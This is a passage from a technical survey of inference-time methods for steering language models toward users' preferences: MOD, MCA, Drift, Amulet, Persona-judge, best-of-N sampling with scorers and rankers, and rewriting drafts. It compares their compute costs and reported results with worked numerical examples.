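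Developers can also apply guidance to blocks of text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, the policy writes several short continuations, and the prefix scorer selects the best one before the policy writes the next block. With four continuations of four tokens each, the scorer judges four candidates for every four tokens of the answer. But the policy writes four times as much text as the user receives. For a response of 512 tokens, the passes are:

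| Method | Policy passes | Guide passes, one objective | Guide passes, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, ten candidates | 512 | 5,120 | 15,360 |
| Blocks, four candidates of four tokens | 2,048 | 512 | 1,536 |
| GenARM | 512 | 512 | 1,536 |
| PARM | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| CLIPer | 512 | 512 | 512 |

The last column assumes that ARGS, blocks and GenARM all use a separate guide for each objective. Blocks of this size save no guide passes compared with GenARM, and they increase the work of the larger model. Longer blocks would need fewer guide passes (only 128 with four candidates of 16 tokens), but the guide would have fewer chances to correct the text. The main advantage of blocks is that the scorer compares actual passages instead of predicting the effect of a single token.

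## Decoding by combining predictions from several models or prompts

A developer who has already trained an expert model for each objective can use multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the experts' next-token probabilities during generation and doesn't need a separate guide model. Other methods replace the experts with a single model run with several different prompts. This removes most or all of the training, but the model still has to run more than once for each token.

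### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

The rearranged formula behind DPO also applies to experts. If an expert has learned the best policy for reward $r_i$, the ratio $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{\,r_i/\beta}$. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this to write the best policy for a weighted reward without any reward model:

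$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{M} \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i} = \;\prod_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy cancels out. The formula assumes that all the experts started from the same reference and trained with the same $\beta$.

Suppose only "teach" or "elicit" can follow "Vaccines". An expert for simple language gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an expert for precise language gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.49$ for "teach" and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.37$ for "elicit". Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43.

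Averaging the probabilities would give almost the same result here, 0.55 and 0.45. The two rules differ more when one expert gives a token a very low probability. If two experts give a token 50 percent and 0.1 percent, the average is 25 percent, but multiplying with equal weights (the geometric mean) gives only about 2 percent before rescaling. Multiplication therefore favors text that has a reasonable probability under every expert.

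The formula is exact for complete responses, but MOD applies it to one token at a time. Suppose two experts each give "teach" and "elicit" a 50 percent chance. After "elicit", both assign the same probabilities to the rest of the answer. After "teach", one expert gives a short ending a 90 percent chance and a long one 10 percent, while the other does the reverse. Applying the formula to complete responses gives "teach" a 37.5 percent chance, because each of its endings is unlikely under one of the experts. The token-by-token rule gives it 50 percent, because the experts' probabilities don't differ until later. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

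Their version also picks the token with the highest product every time instead of sampling. In the first example, it writes "teach" whenever the simple-language expert has a weight above 0.38, so a user with equal weights and a user who cares only about simplicity would get the same word. Changing the weights affects the text only where it changes which token has the highest product.

### The price of running every expert

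MOD requires $M$ trained experts and $M$ forward passes per token. Shi and colleagues call it training-free because changing the weight vector requires no training, but adding an objective requires training another expert. They reduce memory use by storing the experts as adapters on one shared model or by spreading them over several machines, but neither method reduces the number of passes.

Rewarded Soups trains the same number of experts as MOD but merges them into one policy, which needs only a single pass. MOD's extra passes give a better trade-off. Shi and colleagues proved that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, in some cases no average of the experts' weights produces the best policy. In a simple example, two experts differ only in the signs of two matrices that an attention layer multiplies together. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged,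 so the experts behave identically, but averaging their weights sets both matrices to zero. Combining their predictions would preserve that behavior. Experts fine-tuned from the same model are unlikely to differ in this way.

In tests with LLaMA-2-7B, MOD beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8 percent higher. MOD's Pareto front was generally better than MORLHF's on Reddit summaries but worse for harmlessness and humor. On a separate safety task, MOD did slightly worse than MODPO. These are good results for a method that doesn't train a policy for each set of preference weights, though the scores came from reward models.

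MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, whereas merging requires the same architecture and starting point. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion each. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 on a mathematics test, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, below that of any of the three models alone. Finding good weights therefore requires testing. The combination also has to run all 33 billion parameters for every token.

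Some weights can be negative. Setting them to 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety raised the helpfulness score from 7.28 to 8.68 and lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.78. Rewarded Soups, given similarly extreme weights, produced only a repeated word. Anyone who can run an expert trained to be safe and set its weight can therefore use it to make a model unsafe.

### Replacing experts with prompts

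Training an expert shifts a model's probabilities toward an objective, and so does an instruction in the prompt. If the model gives a token a higher probability after the instruction "use plain words" than without it, the increase suggests that the token suits plain language. In the formula for MOD, the ratio $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands in for a reward. A method can compute a similar ratio without training an expert by running one model twice, with and without an instruction.

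Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, use two opposing prompts for each objective. The expert prompt $z_i^{+}$ encourages the objective, and the adversarial prompt $z_i^{-}$ discourages it. Their method, multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA), weights the contrasts as follows:

$$\pi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, \frac{\pi(v \mid z_i^{+}, s)}{\pi(v \mid z_i^{-}, s)}$$

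A ratio can be high even for a token that makes no sense. If a token has a probability of one in ten thousand under the expert prompt and one in a million under the adversarial prompt, the ratio is 100. MCA therefore ignores any token whose probability under the expert prompt is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

MCA adds the ratios, whereas MOD multiplies probabilities, so under MCA a high ratio on one objective can outweigh a very low ratio on another. Suppose a joke has a ratio of 10 for humor and 0.1 for harmlessness. With equal weights, adding the ratios gives a score of 5.05, while multiplying them with the same weights as exponents would give 1.

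MCA does not train a policy, but it needs a reward model for each objective to write its prompts. For each of a few questions, the policy generates a pool of responses and the reward model scores them. MCA then prompts a language model with the best half as examples to get more good responses, and with the worst half to get more bad ones. It keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and repeats the process, which settles after about three rounds. Finally, it gives a strong proprietary model the best and worst responses and asks for instructions that would produce each kind. MCA does not need the reward models once the prompts are written, so they add no computation at inference, but it still depends on the annotations used to train them.

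Using two prompts per objective requires $2M$ passes per token at generation time, twice as many as MOD. The extra passes seem worthwhile, since using only the expert prompts produced a clearly worse front in the tests. Replacing the constructed prompts with a simple request for "helpful" or "harmless" answers also gave worse results, so the reward models helped.

MCA helped most with models that had received little alignment training. On one dataset of conversations, it raised the helpfulness score of the original Llama 2 7B from 0.47 to 1.03. The score of a version already trained with PPO rose only from 2.68 to 2.86, and on another dataset a PPO-trained model became slightly less helpful.

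### Inferring traits from a few comparisons

MOD and MCA both need someone to supply the weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, infer them from 50 to 100 of a user's comparisons. Their method starts with about 40 traits, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", and measures each one with a small language model. The base prompt $s_0$ tells the model that it is an AI assistant, and the trait prompt $s_i$ tells it that it is, for example, an emotional AI assistant. The score of a response for that trait is

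$$r_i(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, s_i)}{\pi(y \mid x, s_0)}$$

For each trait, Drift subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score in every comparison and adds up the differences. It then scales these totals so that their squares sum to one. Suppose the doctor's preferred answers score on average 1.2 higher for "concise" and 0.9 lower for "simple" than the rejected ones. Dividing both differences by $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.9^2} = 1.5$ gives weights of 0.8 for "concise" and −0.6 for "simple".

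No step requires training, and a single comparison can't produce an infinite weight, as it can when fitting a Bradley-Terry model to very few choices. However, Drift considers each trait separately, so if the list includes both "concise" and "brief", it counts the same preference twice. Kim and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which can account for such overlaps, but found it unstable with few examples.

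The inference takes little compute for each user. The small model scores each response once for each of 41 traits and once with a base prompt. Each score takes a single pass because the response is already written. Fifty comparisons contain 100 responses, so they require 4,200 passes. A new comparison adds 84 passes, and the earlier scores can be reused.

On a dataset of simulated users whose choices GPT-4 generated, Drift with 50 comparisons predicted preferences better than a reward model trained on 500. On PRISM, it still worked with 40 comparisons, while the reward models did little better than guessing. But the PRISM test covered only six people, chosen because each had made more than 50 comparisons, far above the dataset's median. Each competing reward model was trained on only one person's data. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons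 did much better than guessing on PRISM, so Drift's advantage over pooled training remains unproven.

During generation, Drift uses only the seven traits with the largest weights, positive or negative. For each token, the large model runs once and the small model runs eight times, once per trait and once with the base prompt. The method then combines the results:

$$\pi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(v \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{7} \left(\frac{\pi(v \mid s, s_i)}{\pi(v \mid s, s_0)}\right)^{p_i/\beta}$$

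Here $p_i$ is the inferred weight of trait $i$. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter small model, the eight small passes roughly double the computation of ordinary decoding. With the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter models that Kim and colleagues also tested, the total is about 2.8 times that of ordinary decoding. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay may increase less than the computation does. Both models must have the same tokenizer.

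With 100 comparisons per invented user, Drift beat the unchanged 8-billion-weight policy 63 percent of the time in GPT-based judging, compared with 52 percent for DPO and 45 percent for PPO. The result supports using a few traits when data is scarce. However, no baseline listed the inferred traits in the large model's prompt. Once Drift has found that the doctor likes concise, technical answers, an instruction to write that way might work nearly as well, without the eight extra passes.

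### Amplifying an instruction

Amulet starts from an instruction that the user has already written. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, run one model with and without the preference in its prompt and treat each token as a small optimization problem. Let $\pi_1$ be the model's probabilities with the preference and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ those without it. At each iteration $t$, the method rewards tokens according to how far the current probabilities $\pi_t$ have moved from the base:

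$$u_t(v) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_t(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

It then updates the probabilities, with penalties for moving too far from $\pi_1$ and from the previous iteration:

$$\pi_{t+1}(v) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta \sum_{j=1}^{t} u_j(v) + \lambda \eta t \log \pi_1(v) + \log \pi_t(v)}{\lambda \eta t + 1}\right)$$

The settings $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ control, respectively, the strength of the preference, the penalty for moving away from $\pi_1$ and the size of each update. Amulet makes dozens of updates per token, but they involve only arithmetic on probabilities that the model has already computed, so the number of passes stays at two per token regardless of the number of updates.

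The updates can in fact be reduced to one step. Each of them only adds multiples of the same log-ratio between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$, so the result after any number of iterations $T$ has the form

$$\pi_T(v) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v) \left(\frac{\pi_1(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}\right)^{c_T}$$

This follows from the paper's update formula, though the paper doesn't put it this way. An exponent of $c = 1$ gives ordinary prompting, and larger values amplify the instruction's effect. With the published settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$), $c_T$ is about 4.5 at 20 iterations, 5.6 at 60 and 6.1 at 100. Suppose "teach" and "elicit" are equally likely without the instruction, and asking for plain words raises "teach" to 60 percent. With 60 iterations, Amulet raises it to 91 percent. A developer could compute the exponent once instead of running the iterations.

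This also fits the experiments, in which scores rose sharply over the first 20 iterations, usually peaked between 40 and 80, and then declined. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest that too many iterations overfit the signal, which only approximates what the user wants.

Amulet had the best reward-model score in 75 percent of 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that uses the same contrast in a single update, was best in 20 percent, and prompting in 2 percent. For creative answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were 0.34 with prompting, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. Some of Amulet's lead over Linear Alignment may come from amplifying the instruction more strongly rather than from the repeated optimization. For verbosity, Amulet was best in only half of the combinations.

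*MATO* (2026) extends this kind of optimization to several objectives. It derives a reward for each objective from prompts, adjusts the balance between objectives around the user's stated weights, and optimizes the next-token probabilities during generation. It needs no policy training or separate reward models. In its tests, generation took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for policies trained with MORLHF or Rewards-in-Context, or about 20 seconds compared with 6 for a 128-token answer. Training took 143.77 hours for MORLHF and 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context. MATO improved most on whichever objective a response served worst, where fixed weights can do the most harm.

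### Persona-judge's draft and judge

Persona-judge, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, uses two prompts but never multiplies their probabilities. It adapts speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes a few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. This speeds up generation because checking several tokens at once takes the large model much less time than writing them one by one. The standard checking rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

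Persona-judge gives both roles to the same model, with a different preference in each prompt. For the doctor, one prompt might ask for expert language and the other for brevity. Each round has five steps:

1. The draft copy writes $\lambda$ tokens, usually four.
2. The judge copy computes its own probabilities for all of these tokens in one pass.
3. The method checks the tokens in order. If the draft gave a token probability $q$ and the judge gives it $p$, the method accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.
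4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the judge rates higher than the draft, in proportion to $p - q$. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the judge.
5. The two copies swap roles.

Suppose, using the numbers from the MOD example, that the draft copy gives "teach" and "elicit" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the judge copy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The draft proposes "teach" 80 percent of the time, and the method accepts it with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent, so the method outputs "teach" 30 percent of the time. The draft proposes "elicit" 20 percent of the time, and the method always accepts it. In the remaining 50 percent of cases, the method rejects "teach" and replaces it with "elicit", the only token to which the judge gives a higher probability than the draft does. The final probabilities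 are 0.3 and 0.7, the same as the judge's.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove this for any pair of distributions. They present the result as evidence that the method is correct, but it also implies that the draft doesn't affect the probabilities of the final text. If the roles are fixed, Persona-judge is equivalent to putting the judge's preference in an ordinary prompt. The method can blend the two preferences only by swapping the roles, so that one prompt determines a few tokens and the other the next few. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from the proof.

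Alternating in this way differs most from MOD when a token is much more likely under one prompt than the other. If each copy judges half the time in the example, "teach" has an average probability of 0.55, close to MOD's 0.57. But a token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 under the two prompts would appear about a quarter of the time, whereas MOD would largely suppress it. Persona-judge also has no weights to adjust. A developer could give one copy more turns as judge, but the paper didn't test this.

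The proof assumes that the draft samples its tokens at random, but the experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, with a limited set of top candidates. The paper doesn't explain how it combined this with the random acceptance test. If the draft always proposed "teach" and the acceptance test stayed the same, the final probabilities would be 0.375 and 0.625, so the draft would have some influence. If the judge also accepted only its most likely token, the result would always be "elicit", as with greedy decoding from the judge's prompt alone. The proof therefore establishes the conclusion about swapping for the method as described, but not for the version used in the experiments.

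### Persona-judge's scores

The main test used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only on example answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two preferences. The table gives the average of four reward-model scores and how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses. Aligner, one of the competing methods, uses a separately trained model to correct finished answers.

| Method | Average reward | GPT-4 wins, helpfulness | GPT-4 wins, harmlessness |
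|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 0.87 | n/a | n/a |
| MORLHF | 0.73 | 14% | 4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.80 | 34% | 64% |
| MOD | 0.84 | 60% | 84% |
| Aligner | 0.90 | 72% | 70% |
| Persona-judge, fixed roles | 0.90 | 80% | 88% |
| Persona-judge, swapping roles | 0.93 | 84% | 98% |

Persona-judge has the highest scores here, but its lead in average reward depends on the draft length. The researchers tried lengths from one to six tokens on the same prompts, and the average reward varied without a pattern between 0.82 and 0.93. The table uses the best of the six results, but their mean is 0.87, the same as the unchanged policy. The low scores for trained policies are also doubtful, since MORLHF's 4 percent on harmlessness is the same figure that suggested a failed training run in the PAD comparison.

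Swapping roles raised the average reward only from 0.90 to 0.93. We might expect a larger gain if blending depended entirely on swapping, although a judge given only the harmlessness prompt could still write helpful answers.

In a more informative comparison, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested Persona-judge against direct use of the same prompts. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, nine traits and two prompt datasets. Averaged over the traits, Persona-judge won between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. It lost only nine of the 162 individual comparisons, five of them on correctness.

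These win rates are surprisingly high for a method that, according to the paper's proof, draws every token from one prompt or the other. Models this small may follow two short prompts in turn better than one prompt that contains everything, or greedy decoding may have changed the rule in a useful way. The paper doesn't compare the method with a program that alternates between the prompts every few tokens without an acceptance test, which would help distinguish these explanations.

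### Persona-judge's running time

Speculative decoding saves time because the draft model is much smaller than the judge, but in Persona-judge the two are the same size. With four draft tokens, each round takes four passes to write the tokens and one to check them. If the judge accepts 90 percent of the tokens it checks, a round yields 4.1 tokens on average, or about 1.2 passes per token. At 50 percent, it yields 1.9 tokens, or 2.6 passes per token. Even if the judge accepts every token, five passes yield five tokens, so the method can't use fewer passes than ordinary decoding.

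The published times for Persona-judge are 8.82 seconds for one objective, 8.91 for two and 9.13 for three. The 3.5 percent increase from one objective to three is no larger than the reported variation between measurements. Further objectives add little time because they go into the same two prompts, as they would with ordinary prompting. The table doesn't include a time for ordinary prompting, so it doesn't show whether Persona-judge is fast by comparison.

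For a response of 512 tokens that serves three objectives, the passes are:

| Method | Passes of the main model | Passes of a small model |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 1,536 | 0 |
| MCA | 3,072 | 0 |
| Drift, seven traits | 512 | 4,096 |
| Amulet, one prompt for all three | 1,024 | 0 |
| Persona-judge, 90% accepted | 625 | 0 |
| Persona-judge, 50% accepted | 1,321 | 0 |

MOD's passes use three different expert models, which have to be trained first, while the other methods use an unchanged policy. MCA and MOD need more computation for each added objective. Amulet and Persona-judge don't, because they rely on the model to combine the preferences given in the prompt.

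### Preferences the model doesn't understand

A method that gets its signal from prompts depends on how well the model already interprets them. If an instruction doesn't change the model's probabilities, the ratio of prompted to unprompted probability is 1 for every token, so raising it to a power has no effect. If the model misinterprets the instruction, amplification makes the mistake worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of Persona-judge's output depends on how well the model recognizes preferences, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not capture some traits.

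With Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, Amulet had the best score for all four preferences tested. With a Qwen2 model of 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary prompting did better for creative and verbose answers. Larger models probably follow instructions correctly more often, which gives Amulet a better signal to amplify.

The father's wish for explanations told as bedtime stories should cause little trouble. Most reward models haven't been trained on this preference, but a language model's training data includes many such stories. A company's unpublished house style is harder because the model can't follow it from its name alone. The prompt would have to describe the rules or include examples. If nobody can put the style into words, an expert model trained on enough comparisons may still learn it. MOD could then combine that expert with others, but this requires the annotation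 and training that prompt-based methods avoid.

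## Choosing among finished responses or rewriting them

Methods that steer each token need the policy's next-token probabilities, which a developer using someone else's model may not have. A developer who can get only finished text from the model can still generate several responses and pick the most suitable one, or have a second model rewrite a draft. Neither approach requires training the policy, but someone usually has to train the model that scores or rewrites its responses.

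### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling generates $K$ complete responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns the response with the highest score. The scorer can be a personal reward model for the doctor or the father, or the weighted sum $R_w$ with that person's weights. Changing the weights can change which response is returned and requires no training.

Suppose the scorer ranks responses exactly as the user would, with no ties. If the policy writes $K+1$ responses, each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best one is among the first $K$ is therefore

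$$\frac{K}{K+1}$$

This is the win rate of best-of-N against a single response from the same policy.

We can also calculate how far the method moves from the policy. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. For a single response, all values of $u$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The best of $K$ responses falls below $u$ only if all $K$ do, which has probability $u^K$, so its density is $K u^{K-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the divergence from the policy:

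$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The divergence equals this limit unless there are ties, which make it smaller. For $K = 10$, the win rate is 10/11, or 90.9 percent, and the divergence is at most 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. A policy restricted to the best quarter of its usual responses would have about the same divergence.

| Candidates, $K$ | Win rate against one response | Divergence, at most |
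|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 2.05 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

The second candidate adds 16.7 points to the win rate, while the eleventh through twentieth together add only 4.3. Each candidate takes the same amount of computation.

The density $K u^{K-1}$ is at most $K$, so best-of-ten can't make any response more than ten times as likely. If one in a thousand of the policy's explanations is a bedtime story, ten candidates have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and 64 candidates have about a 6 percent chance. Guided decoding has no such limit, because it can favor the story from the first word.

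Best-of-ten showed the same weakness in tests of PAD, the guided decoding method of Chen and colleagues. It took 1,250 seconds, about five times as long as guided decoding. It raised the harmlessness score from 0.83 to 1.09 and the helpfulness score from 1.06 to 1.21, while guidance raised them to 1.03 and 1.34. But it raised the humor score only from −0.92 to −0.78, while guidance raised it to 0.82. Even that small gain may be chance, because the humor score for best-of-ten had a standard deviation of 0.34 across three runs. The policy probably made few jokes, so the scorer had little to choose from.

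### Computation and waiting time

Ten candidates require ten times the computation of one, but the user doesn't necessarily wait ten times as long. Each time a graphics processor loads the model's weights to generate a token, it can apply them to many candidates at once. The candidates can also be generated on separate machines. In the PAD test, best-of-ten took slightly more than ten times as long as one ordinary response, so it apparently gained little from parallel processing.

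Even with unlimited hardware, the user sees nothing until the slowest candidate is complete and the scorer has evaluated every candidate. Guided decoding can show each word as soon as the model generates it.

Scoring also adds computation. A reward model scores a finished response quickly, in one pass, but processing each token takes about as much arithmetic as generating it with a model of the same size. Best-of-ten with a reward model as large as the generator therefore takes roughly 20 times the computation of generating one response.

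Users who ask the same question can share one set of candidates. The system can apply both the doctor's scorer and the father's scorer to the same answers to "How do vaccines work?", so it generates the answers once and scores them twice. This works only if the prompt contains nothing about the user and the candidates differ in ways that matter to both users. The Community Alignment experiments showed that independent responses from one model are often too similar to meet the second condition.

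### A small ranker for large pools

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) treat personalization as a matching problem. They argue that an ordinary model with some of a user's history in its prompt already writes some responses that suit the user, and that the difficulty is picking them out.

They tested this on nine datasets. Three are for writing short texts in the user's style (news headlines, research paper titles and rewritten tweets), three for writing long answers to questions about arts, lifestyle and society, and three for explaining why a product or place on Amazon, Yelp or Google suits the user. Each response gets a ROUGE-L score from 0 to 1, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference text for that user.

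When the researchers used ROUGE-L itself to pick the best candidate, the score kept rising as they increased the number of candidates to 64. The best of four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, achieved at most 23 percent of this gain on any dataset and less than 12 percent on eight of the nine. On the long answers, its choice from 64 candidates was no better than a single response.

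However, part of the possible gain comes from noise in the scores. The highest of 64 noisy scores will exceed the highest of ten even if the user likes all the responses equally. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, agreed with ROUGE-L on the best candidate in only 12 to 37 percent of pools, so some of the top candidates probably scored highest because of chance word matches.

Ma and colleagues replace the reward model with a much smaller ranker, built as follows:

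1. They take the policy's internal representation of the prompt, the user's profile and the candidate. Each is a list of 3,584 numbers from the model's final layer.
2. They join the three lists and feed them to a small network with 2.8 million weights, which outputs one score.
3. For training, the policy writes 64 candidates per prompt, and the program labels each with its ROUGE-L score against the reference text.
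4. The network learns to predict these labels after adjustment for the average and spread within each pool.

The ranker needs no preference comparisons and no separate training for each user, but it does need reference texts, another kind of personal data, for many training users.

With 64 candidates, the ranker chose better than the best of the four general reward models on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048 points. An 8-billion-weight reward model fine-tuned separately for each dataset did better still. A 30-million-weight version of the ranker achieved 45 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's gain.

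The following times are for one prompt with 64 short candidates on a single A6000 processor:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Generate the candidates | 0.65 s |
| Score them with a general reward model | 2.38 s |
| Compute the ranker's inputs in a separate pass | 0.13 s |
| Score them with the ranker | 0.000098 s |

The ranker scores responses 24,000 times as fast as a reward model if it can reuse numbers that the policy computed while writing them. The published code computes those numbers again, which reduces the speedup to about 18 times. The reward models also ran on slower software.

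For short texts, the whole process takes 3.03 seconds with a reward model and 0.78 seconds with the ranker as the team ran it, so the ranker makes it about four times as fast. A ranker cannot reduce the time needed to generate the answers, which is about 11 seconds for 64 long ones.

To avoid generating a pool of candidates, Ma and colleagues also used the ranker to guide a single response, changing the token probabilities only where the policy was uncertain. On short texts and long answers, this did about as well as choosing from two to four candidates. But the scores barely changed when they made the guidance ten times as strong or restricted it to a small share of the tokens. Much of the gain may come from always taking the most likely token, whereas the pool candidates were sampled at random.

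A further test raises doubts about how much the ranker personalizes its choices. On the three recommendation datasets, the researchers swapped in another user's profile or fitted preferences when selecting each user's response. Scores changed by at most 0.0008, both for their ranker and for the trained personalized reward models they compared it with. They explain that the prompt had already personalized every candidate. The ranker seems to have learned what users' reference texts generally look like, and much less about how users differ. If so, it couldn't choose between the doctor's answer and the father's in a shared pool.

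### When the scorer is wrong

Selection favors candidates that the user would like and also candidates that the scorer overrates. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a large error in its favor. We can estimate the effect by assuming that the scores and the user's true preferences both follow bell curves with a known correlation. The win rates against a single response are then approximately:

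| Correlation between score and preference | 10 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 63% |
| −0.2 | 41% | 37% |

A weak scorer wastes most of the computation, but more candidates still help a little. If the scorer tends to give higher scores to responses this user dislikes, more candidates make the result worse. A general reward model that gives higher scores to long, thorough answers could make the results worse for the doctor.

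Ma and colleagues found such losses with general reward models. When the number of candidates rose from one to 64, the ROUGE-L score of InternLM2-Reward's choices fell by 0.038 on paper titles and 0.025 on tweets. The score of Skywork-Reward-V2's choices fell by 0.022 on paper titles but rose by 0.019 on Amazon explanations. The reward models probably picked titles that were good in general but unlike the ones the users had written.

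The bell-curve model is optimistic in assuming that the correlation is the same for ordinary and extreme scores. A reward model is less reliable on unusual text, so its highest scores may be the least trustworthy. Guided decoding can push responses further toward these high scores than best-of-N can. When Chen and colleagues strengthened PAD's guidance, reward scores rose at first, but beyond a certain strength the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell. Best-of-N is safer with an imperfect scorer because it returns only complete responses that the policy wrote without guidance, and because $K$ limits how much more likely a bad response can become.

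### Spending more on the scorer

A developer can also use extra computation to judge the candidates. P-GenRM, the reward model of Zhang, Lin and colleagues that writes out its evaluations, can repeat an evaluation before giving a final score. Its best setting uses 16 evaluations based on the user's own history and eight based on the histories of similar users. The model averages each group of scores and adds the two averages.

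Accuracy at predicting users' choices rose from 72.7 to 75.9 percent on data from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and from 65.3 to 68.1 percent on PRISM. The standard error was about 1.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, so the PRISM gain is clearer. Consulting 16 similar users instead of eight reduced accuracy to 72.6 and 64.6 percent, slightly below that of a single scoring. The additional users were presumably less similar, but the group's average still counted for half of the total.

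Generating 24 evaluations instead of one increased the time to process the Chatbot Arena test set on eight A100 processors by 62 percent, from 14 minutes 16 seconds to 23 minutes 5 seconds. The evaluations run in parallel, and those for the same user share one reading of the prompt. The amount of generated text rises much more than the processing time, because the model still has to write all 24 evaluations.

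This would take a lot of compute in best-of-N. If P-GenRM compares two responses at a time, finding the best of ten takes nine comparisons, or 216 written evaluations. The scorer would then probably write far more text than the policy. Such a scorer makes more sense in training, where the developer needs its judgments only once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it this way with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Three AI judges rated the model's personalized responses at 2.95 out of 5 before training and 3.35 afterward, compared with 3.21 for a 72-billion-weight model without this training.

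### Letting the user choose

A system can avoid scorer errors by showing users all the candidates. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study how many responses a single model must offer to satisfy people who disagree. In their main setting, the user picks a favorite, though they note that a small model could predict the choice.

A policy that offers $K$ responses is robustly aligned at level $f(K)$ if, for every prompt and any rival policy that offers one response, a randomly chosen user prefers one of the $K$ responses to the rival's with probability at least $f(K)$. Universal alignment means that $f(K)$ approaches 1 as $K$ grows.

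Cai and Zheng prove that the best level anyone can guarantee for all populations with $K$ responses is $K/(K+1)$. The win rate of best-of-N has the same formula, but this guarantee is much stronger because the rival response can come from any policy, not just the same one. Guaranteeing 90 percent takes nine responses, and guaranteeing 99 percent takes 99.

This works only if the policy writes varied responses. In the earlier example with a 70 percent majority for long answers, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ produced a policy that wrote the long answer 99.9 percent of the time. Four samples from that policy would include a short answer for the doctor only 0.4 percent of the time. If the policy wrote each kind half the time, four samples would include a short answer 94 percent of the time.

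Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the same problem. It trains a policy to win at least half of all comparisons with any other policy. If most users prefer one response, the policy always produces that response, so further samples are identical. For NLHF, Cai and Zheng construct populations in which the guaranteed win rate stays close to 50 percent no matter how many samples users see.

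They propose training for variety through a game with $K+1$ players. Each player writes one response and scores when a random user prefers it to the other $K$. They look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same policy and none can gain by changing it. When all players use the same policy, each wins at most $1/(K+1)$ of the time. At equilibrium, no other policy can win more often than that against $K$ copies of the equilibrium policy, so the $K$ copies win at least $K/(K+1)$ of the time.

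Such a policy is less suited to giving a single answer. If it was trained for ten responses but shows only one, the guarantee falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Training may also be difficult, because there is no general proof that players learning against copies of themselves reach an equilibrium when $K$ is greater than 1.

This design uses one model for everybody and needs no personal reward models or stored user data, but readers have to choose among the responses themselves. Since annotators need 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, few people will want to read nine.

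### Rewriting a draft

A correction model takes the prompt and a finished draft and writes an improved response. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ the correction model, the probability of a final response $y$ is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\; \mu(y \mid x, y_0)$$

where the sum covers all possible drafts $y_0$. Unlike best-of-N, this can produce text that the policy would almost never write.

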